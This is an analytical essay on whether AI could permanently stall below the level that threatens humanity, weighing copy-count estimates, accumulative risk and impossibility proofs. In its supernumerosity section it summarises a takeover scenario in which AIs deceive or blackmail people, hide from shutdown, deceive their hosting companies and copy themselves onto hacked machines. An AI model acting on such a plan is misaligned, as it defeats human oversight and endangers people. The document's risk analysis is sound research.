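# The technical plateau: could AI stall for good before it can threaten humanity?

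## What is a technical plateau, and what must it rule out?

A technical plateau is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) stops improving, for scientific reasons, before anyone builds a system that could threaten humanity's survival. Of the ways humanity might survive the development of advanced AI, this one requires the least effort, because there would be no such system to control or ban. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne named this possibility in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) and gave several reasons to doubt it.

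The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that at least one of these is false. Cappelen and colleagues call each way humanity could survive a "survival story", and they describe four. In the technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the cultural plateau, humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some extremely powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

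Someone who expects either plateau denies the first premise, while someone who relies on alignment or oversight accepts it and denies the second. A defender of the technical plateau therefore doesn't have to say what a very capable AI would want or whether anyone could stop it. They must instead defend a claim about the limits of a science, and that claim has to hold for as long as people pursue the science. Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden in this way, so that sceptics about AI risk have to explain how humanity survives rather than only find fault with stories of destruction.

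The list of four stories may be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive because well-behaved AIs keep badly behaved ones in check. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne readily added this as a fifth story and called their scheme one useful way among others of dividing up possible futures. The addition doesn't affect the technical plateau, because it is another way for the second premise to fail.

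### How powerful is "extremely powerful"?

Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful AI as AI with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. The definition doesn't depend on test scores or comparisons with human intelligence. A system could outperform every living mathematician and still not meet the definition. Systems no smarter than people might meet it if enough of them ran at once, a danger they call "supernumerosity".

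"Survival" also has a special sense here, because the authors count three outcomes as existential risks: extinction; near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; and a loss of autonomy, in which AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own future. They exclude a mere loss of control, in which AI holds political power but allows people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The more outcomes count as destruction, the less capability AI may need to cause one, and the lower the level at which it must stall for the technical plateau to hold. To rule out catastrophes that kill millions, which the authors treat as a separate category, AI would have to stall at a still lower level.

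The time frame is a few thousand years, although Cappelen and colleagues think their challenges also apply to shorter ones. This includes slow harms as well as sudden ones. When the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pressed them on risks that build up gradually, they answered with a test case in which fairly weak AI systems cause human extinction over hundreds of years. They do not count this as a technical plateau, because the systems turned out to be powerful enough to cause extinction. So AI that seems weak at any given moment may still not have plateaued in their sense. It has to stall at a level that people could live alongside for centuries without fatal damage.

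Cappelen and colleagues single out two ways AI could destroy humanity, through misuse by a terrorist group or as "rogue" AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. They interpret the technical plateau strongly, so that it rules out both. The two routes probably require different levels of ability. A rogue system would have to plan over long periods and overcome people trying to stop it. A terrorist group already has the intention, the money and the people, and needs from the AI only what it lacks, perhaps the expertise to make a deadly virus. To rule out both routes, AI must stall below the lower of the two levels, which is plausibly the one for misuse.

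In some misuse cases, a weak AI might give only a marginal boost to an organisation that was already very powerful. The paper allows that one could then say the organisation, rather than the AI, destroyed humanity. On that reading, the technical plateau could hold even in a world where the attack succeeded, so it would not guarantee humanity's survival.

Cappelen and colleagues describe the barrier in two different ways. When they introduce the story, they write that researchers never figure out how to make extremely powerful AI systems because the science is too difficult. When they turn to policy, they write that such systems will never emerge "because there is no way to build them". Humanity would survive in either case, even if a workable design exists and nobody finds it in three thousand years. But the first version is a prediction that every research group will fail over all that time,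 and it is hard to see what could justify much confidence in it short of evidence for the second. The difference matters in practice because Cappelen and colleagues infer that under a strong technical plateau, safety research should turn to less dramatic harms, such as malfunctions, misinformation and the enfeeblement of people who rely on machines, and this is good advice only if the barrier is real.

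### How developers make a language model

Most arguments for a plateau concern large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts.

The first stage is pretraining. A computer runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and nudges the parameters so that the right tokens become more probable. Developers track progress with a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, take the probability that the model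 gave it, take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens predicted and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.4 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". Its loss is about 2.30. A better model that gives the same three words 0.1, 0.5 and 0.16 has a loss of about 1.61. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, as e raised to the power of the loss. The first model has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words at every step, and the second has a perplexity of 5.

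After pretraining alone, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Later training makes it useful, and a large part of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program scores the attempt, and the training adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. Developers then add software, called a "harness", that lets the model run code or use other tools. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

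All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A larger model needs more compute for each token, and more training text means more tokens to process.

Loss measures prediction, and Raschka notes that it does not measure success at tasks. How much weight to give it is a matter of judgement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If he is right, a lasting stall in pretraining would be serious for the whole field, but it would still not be a technical plateau.

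### Four kinds of stall

People use "plateau" for at least four things: slower progress, a stall of one method, a long but temporary stall, and a permanent ceiling below the dangerous level. Only the last is the survival story, in which AI never becomes able to threaten humanity.

Slowing progress is easy to mistake for a ceiling. On an imaginary scale, AI gains one unit this year and the dangerous level is five units away. If each year's gain is half the one before (1, ½, ¼ and so on), the total never exceeds 2 and AI never reaches the dangerous level. If the gains are instead 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, progress also slows every year, but the total has no upper limit and passes 5 in the eighty-third year. After three years the totals are 1.75 and 1.83, so a few years of slowing growth can't show whether AI will stop short of the dangerous level or only take longer to reach it. To rule out the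 danger, a ceiling must also be below that level. If AI stopped improving for ever at six units, it would have reached a plateau, but humanity would still be living with extremely powerful AI.

A single method can also stall while AI as a whole advances, as pretraining did, at least at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz of Don't Worry About the Vase reads the company's figures as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On his reading, nearly all the gains in that period came from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before answering. Pretraining then began to improve again.

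The same point applies to language models as a class. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, expects language models to fall short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. But he thinks it is obvious that transformative AI will come eventually, and he denies that the failure of language models would make it any safer. If they prove inadequate, people will build something else, and he thinks ten or twenty years is more than enough time to invent a new technique and scale it up. He objects to critics who argue that a text predictor could never become a powerful agent, perhaps because it has no robot body, and then treat the whole danger as refuted. He replies that if AI needs a body to become a powerful agent, people will sooner or later give it one.

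In June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines keep getting better, with each version of the program Stockfish easily beating the last, and that they will not take over the world. On an exam made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would score 50 per cent for ever. Language models might likewise go on improving at some things and always lack others that matter. A technical plateau therefore allows AI to improve without end at chess, translation or proving theorems, provided that no AI system of any kind ever acquires the combination of abilities that threatens humanity. Byrnes's claim is narrower, because it covers only language models.

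A long but temporary stall is not enough for this survival story. Suppose that developers run out of useful training text and take sixty years to find a way round the problem. That would feel like a permanent plateau to most people alive today, but it is only 2 per cent of three thousand years, and the first premise comes true afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues make this reply to two common arguments for a plateau, that scaling up language models cannot produce the ability to plan and that human-written data will run short. Both arguments, they reply, may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia. They also think that if every survival story is going to fail, people should want it to happen later. A sixty-year stall would also give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight, but humanity's long-term survival would then depend on one of those, not on the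 plateau.

### Where the technical plateau shades into the cultural one

In one kind of overlap, extremely powerful AI is impossible to build, but humanity does not know this and bans the research anyway. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a castaway on a desert island to whom two companies each send a boat. The castaway can board only one, and there is no point arguing over which company deserves the credit. The chance of rescue depends on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. Cappelen and colleagues similarly ask how likely a ban would be if there were no scientific barrier.

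The two kinds of plateau also overlap in a way that is harder to dismiss, because scientific progress depends on money, talent and supportive norms as well as on facts about algorithms. The paper gives a hypothetical case in which AI research struggles because of short funding and the norms among machine-learning researchers. This could count as either kind of plateau. The paper leaves the choice to the reader, noting that its main challenges to both stories would still apply.

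The difference between a technical plateau and a shortage of funds matters more when the plateau has to be permanent. A law of nature holds whether or not anyone cooperates, whereas a shortage of funds lasts only while every government, company and rich enthusiast in the world keeps declining to pay, and the first to change its mind would have no competitors. Cappelen and colleagues require a ban to be an equilibrium, an arrangement stable enough to last, because it has to protect humanity for thousands of years. A plateau caused by lack of funding has to meet the same requirement with nobody enforcing it. Evidence that research has become expensive or unfashionable is therefore weak evidence for a technical plateau.

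Deliberate limits are clearly not technical plateaus. In his essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that rival developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools for monitoring them. He did not give a level or a start date for the first limit.

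If the industry adopted such limits and kept to them, AI progress might level off by choice, though from a distance it could look as if it had hit a scientific barrier. A promise not to go further makes sense only if going further is possible. The limits would not create a cultural plateau either, because that requires a ban that binds everyone for millennia, and this promise would lapse once its conditions were met.

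### The case against, in outline

Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to the technical plateau. First, once AI reaches roughly human ability, people can use it to improve AI, so that each gain speeds up the next and may carry the technology far beyond the human level. Second, even without that, millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems could come into conflict with people and destroy them. Third, there is evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, is near. With added compute, models have gained new abilities and improved much as "scaling laws", formulas fitted to earlier results, predicted.

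## How capable must AI be to threaten humanity?

A ceiling on AI progress protects humanity only if it lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so the case for relying on a plateau depends on where that level is. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. If only superintelligence could destroy humanity, AI could match the best human scientists and engineers, stall there permanently, and the plateau would still protect us. If large numbers of human-level systems could destroy humanity, AI would have to stall sooner. If much weaker systems could cause fatal damage over centuries, the ceiling may have to be lower than the models that companies already sell.

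### Danger from numbers

Supernumerosity is the danger posed by the large number of AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2024 article for this idea, *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Their scenario of millions of AIs running much of the economy and controlling many weapons requires only AGI. They imagine AI companies developing it within a few decades.

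This argument would still hold if superintelligence were proven impossible. To prevent the threat, a plateau would have to keep AI below the human level or keep human-level systems scarce. Vredenburgh accordingly describes the plateau as a limit either on very capable systems or on the number of suitably intelligent ones. Scarcity looks hard to maintain because AI is easy to copy. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but a company that has trained one AI engineer can run a second as soon as it has a free computer.

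### How many copies could run at once?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough hardware to run a great many copies. The estimate is a simple division:

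years of running time = training compute ÷ (compute to run one copy for a second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the compute that transformative AI would need. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million years

The compute that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

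Karnofsky's inputs describe an imagined system of about 2036. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, with nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to a New York Times figure that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. That is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's training figure. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the older GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token. It also estimates, based on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day.

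Suppose GPT-6 Astra uses about as much compute per token as GPT-5. With values near the middle of both ranges, 250 billion FLOP per token and 2.5 million tokens per working day, a day's work takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The training compute would then be enough for 1.6 billion working days, or about 6.4 million people working full-time for a year. The ends of the ranges give 800,000 and 50 million people. Karnofsky's copies run around the clock, so his figure would be equivalent to about 1.4 billion full-time workers, more than 200 times the 6.4 million estimated here.

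However, the compute behind one model is only a small part of the world's supply. Li and Bye (2026) made a wider estimate for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of a scarce kind of memory to work out how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that each chip could run.

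| Estimate | Hardware | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Compute that trained an imagined human-level AI | 1.4 billion for a year |
| Illustration with 2026 training compute | Compute that trained GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 million for a year (range 0.8 million to 50 million) |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's hardware for running models in 2025 | 7 million (90% interval 0.4 million to 300 million) |
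| Li and Bye | AI chips made from 2025 to 2027, running the best models | 140 million to 700 million |

Li and Bye found that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheaper model, and that together these agents would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

Capacity is also rising quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are much better at running agents. In one benchmark, NVIDIA's GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and its older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as the industry's, its 7 million digital workers of October 2025 would have become about 32 million a year later, and would pass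 600 million by October 2028. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. If it fell to 2.6-fold a year after October 2026, the figure for October 2028 would be about 220 million.

All these figures measure only working hours on tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI noted that the models of 2025 could not do many human tasks, however much compute they used. The first AI that can do them may also cost more to run. Recent models solve hard problems partly by producing long chains of reasoning before they answer, and if human-level work needs a great deal of this, there will be far fewer of the first human-level systems. But even if each one cost a hundred times as much to run, the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could still do the work of more than a million people. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects the hardware that trains a very powerful model to be able to run millions of instances,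 each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in the technology's promise, but the simple division gives a similar number of copies, so human-level AI will probably be numerous if it arrives.

### Would numbers be enough?

Karnofsky asked in that post whether human-level AIs could overthrow humanity if, for whatever reason, they coordinated to do so, but he did not argue that they would attack.

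Karnofsky answered the objection that software has no body by arguing that AIs could recruit human allies through promises, deception or blackmail, make money on financial markets, and control robots and military equipment remotely. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. People would try to switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs would need servers that were safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent servers for them, or the AIs might deceive the company that runs them about what its machines were doing. Keeping AI rare might not help, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto any computers it hacked or rented.

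Karnofsky called these details speculative, and conspirators with only human-level ability could fail at many points. They would make mistakes and leave traces, and the world's armies and police forces would have their own AI. The outcome depends mostly on whether the AIs coordinate. If many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power might restrain any one attacker, but Karnofsky thought this balance would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people.

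AIs might not all side against humanity. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to Dung, sketched a simple model in which some AIs have goals compatible with humanity's and others don't. If the two groups bargain, each gets resources roughly in proportion to its numbers, and humanity survives on the friendly group's share. Humanity's prospects are worse if the groups fight, if destroying humanity is easy even with defenders present, or if the friendly AIs are less capable than the others. The model leaves open how many AIs would be in each group. Millions of copies of one AI would share the same training, so a flaw in one copy's goals could well be present in all of them.

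Another critic, Rory Svarc, objected that conflict need not end in destruction, since states have conflicting goals and seek power but do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues replied that peace between states depends on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and that humanity could hardly deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. This is a good answer for superintelligence but a much weaker one for supernumerosity, because people might still be able to seriously harm AIs no cleverer than themselves. Two other points in their reply apply better to human-level systems. Over thousands of years, even states run a serious risk of an extinction-level war, and AIs may have unusually strong reasons to fight if people constantly destroy and replace them and take the products of their labour.

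But even if Svarc and Dung are right, their arguments don't support the technical plateau. If AIs could destroy humanity but don't want to, humanity survives through alignment. If people or friendly AIs hold hostile AIs back, it survives through oversight or Dung's additional story. In all these cases, AI has already become extremely powerful. The plateau requires AIs to be unable to destroy humanity, however many there are and even if they tried. They might be unable to because they can't keep a secret plan going for months, for example, but lacking a motive wouldn't count. AI that matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks would have the abilities people use to run companies and armies, so a plateau at human level is probably too high to rely on, even though nobody can show that such AIs would win.

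### Slow damage from weaker AI

The dangerous level could be lower still. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is the possibility that less severe disruptions build up over a long time and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

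She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2035. Convincing fake videos make it almost impossible to tell what is true, and propagandists exploit them. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments adopt mass surveillance, citizens censor themselves, and trust in the media and public institutions falls. Trading algorithms make markets more volatile. Each problem makes others harder to manage, although no single AI system could have caused so much damage.

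Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue that a technical plateau would not remove the risk. Her analogy is a financial crisis, which can happen even if no single bank is powerful enough to wreck the world economy. Banks depend on one another and gradually become fragile, and then some event exposes the weakness they share. She adds that there may be little warning. While the system still had some resilience, a bank short of cash could borrow from another, so its troubles did not lead to stricter regulation. Weak AI throughout politics, the economy and the armed forces might likewise do damage that nobody notices in time.

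It is unclear how likely such a collapse is. Kasirzadeh's scenario is hypothetical, and parts of it require fairly strong AI. For instance, small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, which is closer to misuse than to gradual decline. The least supported step is the last, from damaged institutions to a collapse that humanity never recovers from. Karnofsky considers civilisation robust because it has been through world wars and drastic changes in communication and ways of life without seeming to come close to collapse. But his evidence covers little more than a century, and the survival story has to hold for thousands of years. Even without a collapse, a gradual loss of human autonomy would also count as an existential catastrophe.

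Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a case is by definition no technical plateau. This is consistent, but it makes the plateau much harder to establish. Even if progress stopped tomorrow and every laboratory confirmed it, nobody could tell from facts about algorithms alone whether this was a technical plateau. They would also need to know what the existing systems would do to governments, markets and armies over the next three thousand years. The answer might depend on the society, because a model that is harmless where institutions are strong could be fatal where they are weak.

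The reply also affects what people should do after a stall. If accumulative risk is real, the "less dramatic" harms left for safety researchers to work on, such as misinformation and enfeeblement, are among the ways humanity could be destroyed, so reducing them would help it survive. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of whole social systems, much as central banks use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

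Vredenburgh would also widen the definition of existential risk to include a future in which people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing, perhaps because AIs have taken most of the resources. That would again lower the level of capability that counts as dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the wider definition may be useful for some purposes, but doubt that this outcome is likely. They question why AIs that had reduced people to subsistence while competing for resources would stop there.

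### Where models stood in late 2026

AI companies publish their own danger thresholds, and Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with existing weapons, and the higher one covers new kinds. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

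Both thresholds are relevant because the strong reading of the plateau rules out humanity's destruction through misuse as well as by rogue AI, and a group that wanted to destroy humanity might well choose a virus. But neither threshold marks the level at which AI would have to stall, since a weapon could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. It seems that advice from a model could not make up for a lack of practical skill. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and a terrorist group might recruit trained biologists. The models tested were also well over a year old by the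 end of 2026.

Publicly available models may not be the best guide to what AI can do. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. A model can be hard to control without being able to threaten humanity, and employees' fears do not measure what it can do. If the report is accurate, though, any plateau would have to begin at or above a level that many employees at these companies already consider unsafe to release.

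## Is there a barrier in principle to human-level or superhuman AI?

The strongest support for a permanent technical plateau would be a proof that no machine could ever become capable enough to threaten humanity, because no amount of money, talent or time could overcome that limit. Several philosophers and scientists believe they have found such a barrier. Some argue that the idea of superhuman intelligence is confused. Others claim to have proved that a machine cannot match the human mind, or that people could never train one to do so.

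### Does "more intelligent than a human" mean anything?

Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that the concept of superintelligence is incoherent. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, using language and creating new things, and these abilities may have no common scale. If a machine is better than a person at algebra but worse at judging character, which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets, and there may be no correct weighting. In that case, engineers could improve one ability after another without ever producing a mind more intelligent than ours overall.

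Many psychologists believe people have a "general intelligence" that correlates with many different mental abilities. Others consider it a statistical artefact, and even if it is real in people, it might not exist in machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers therefore restates the case for superhuman AI without using the word "intelligence" or needing to measure it. His version makes three assumptions. First, some ability, G, amplifies itself, so that systems with more of G are at least proportionately better at building systems with still more of it. Programming might be an example, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. Second, people can build a system that has more of G than they do. Third, a large enough rise in G brings a rise in some other ability, H, that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons.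 If all three are true, G and H will both climb far above the human level unless something intervenes.

Any of these conditions could fail. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle to G's growth, and he calls the link between G and H a substantive open question. Programming ability might improve greatly without any gain in the ability to wage war. The incoherence objection keeps some force here, because if abilities are separate, rapid progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the others. That is a reason to forecast cautiously, but it doesn't imply a limit on any of the abilities.

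Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, gave a shorter reply, which Cappelen and colleagues report. He imagined a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. It would get through about 32,000 years of thinking every second. Even a mind only a thousand times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. We could compare such a mind with a human one by measuring speed alone.

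Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he would not call the faster mind more intelligent, but the label makes no difference to what the mind could do. It would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a ship to arrive, so it would gain most in work such as software and planning. And if no human could solve some problem, however long they thought about it, a mind that only thinks human thoughts faster couldn't solve it either.

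AI could be dangerous even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A system that is better than people at every skill that matters in a conflict is more capable than they are, however those skills are weighted. A system with uneven abilities could also be dangerous if it were excellent at hacking and virology but bad at poetry. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss a related objection, that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks, with no neat formal definition. They reply that a machine that had mastered the same rules of thumb as humans would still clearly be dangerous. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence, since human-level systems may be dangerous enough if there are many of them.

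### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

An impossibility proof can be valid without ruling out dangerous AI. It may show only that no machine can be perfect or handle every conceivable case, and a machine could be dangerous without doing either. If the same steps would also rule out the human brain, the proof must contain an error.

The oldest of the well-known proofs comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version of it. Both start from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could follow. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts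 the sentence. A consistent system never proves a contradiction, so it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes the main steps of the argument that Lucas and Penrose built on this:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove.
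3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. A sufficiently strong system can prove that conditional statement too, so the mathematician has no advantage there. To know that the sentence itself is true, the mathematician must first know that the system is consistent, and people may be unable to tell whether a machine complicated enough to rival a person is consistent. It also isn't clear that people are consistent. Mathematicians publish mistakes and sometimes believe contradictory things, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent reasoners, whether human or machine. The argument therefore wouldn't apply to a machine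 that guessed, made mistakes and corrected them, as people do.

Chalmers adds that the argument wouldn't rule out AI even if it were sound. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but he accepts that they are physical processes in a mechanical system. Engineers could then try to build a device that used the same processes, because AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. Lucas and Penrose's argument would then show that developers were using the wrong hardware, which might delay them for a long time. A machine might also be able to design a virus even if it could never prove one particular sentence of arithmetic.

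### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have spent several years defending a different argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) set out an early version in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that AGI would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, but that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no computer program can implement such a model. They conclude that there can be no AGI.

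Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* extends this to the whole mind. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs its argument roughly as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
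4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts what they do.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level or superhuman intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. A jet engine is complicated, but equations can in principle describe what each part does. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, depends on its context, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

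The most recent statement of the argument, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), depends on a property called ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often has a multiplier of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, and so loses about 5 per cent each time. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about half of one per cent of it left. A few enormous winners account for the difference, so the average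 is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply this to machine learning. A model learns by reducing its average error on a set of examples. The usual theory of why it should also succeed on new examples assumes that they come from the same stable distribution, meaning that the mix of cases stays the same. But people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a model handles in use will always differ from those it trained on, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in the world. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

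That conclusion goes well beyond the premises, because a system may still succeed without a guarantee that it will. Nobody can guarantee that a surgeon trained in one hospital will do well in another, but most do. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and Rapaport points out that human drivers don't meet this standard either. An AI that behaved imperfectly, but within the range of human ability, would still be AGI.

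Rapaport also points out that "cannot" may mean either that nobody now knows how to model a complex system or that no such model could ever exist. The halting problem in computer science is an impossibility of the second kind. No program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, because assuming that one can leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of this sort in the book. Its evidence concerns existing mathematics, and when Landgrebe and Smith rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Calculus is less than four centuries old, and Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined it. The technical plateau has to last a few thousand years, and present ignorance is a weak barrier over that long a period.

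The human brain is the hardest case for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that the brain is physical. They also write that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. So a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can do only what a mathematical model specifies, and that people will never obtain the right model. But evolution produced the brain by trial and error, without a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no process of search or training could do the same in a machine, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show this.

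*Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison weakens the paper's argument in two ways. Forecasts are partial, and people still plan harvests and sea voyages around them. And a simulated chess player makes real chess moves, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Rapaport argues that when the thing imitated is a way of handling information, the imitation can be the real thing. Likewise, a partial emulation of a military strategist would produce real plans, which an army could carry out.

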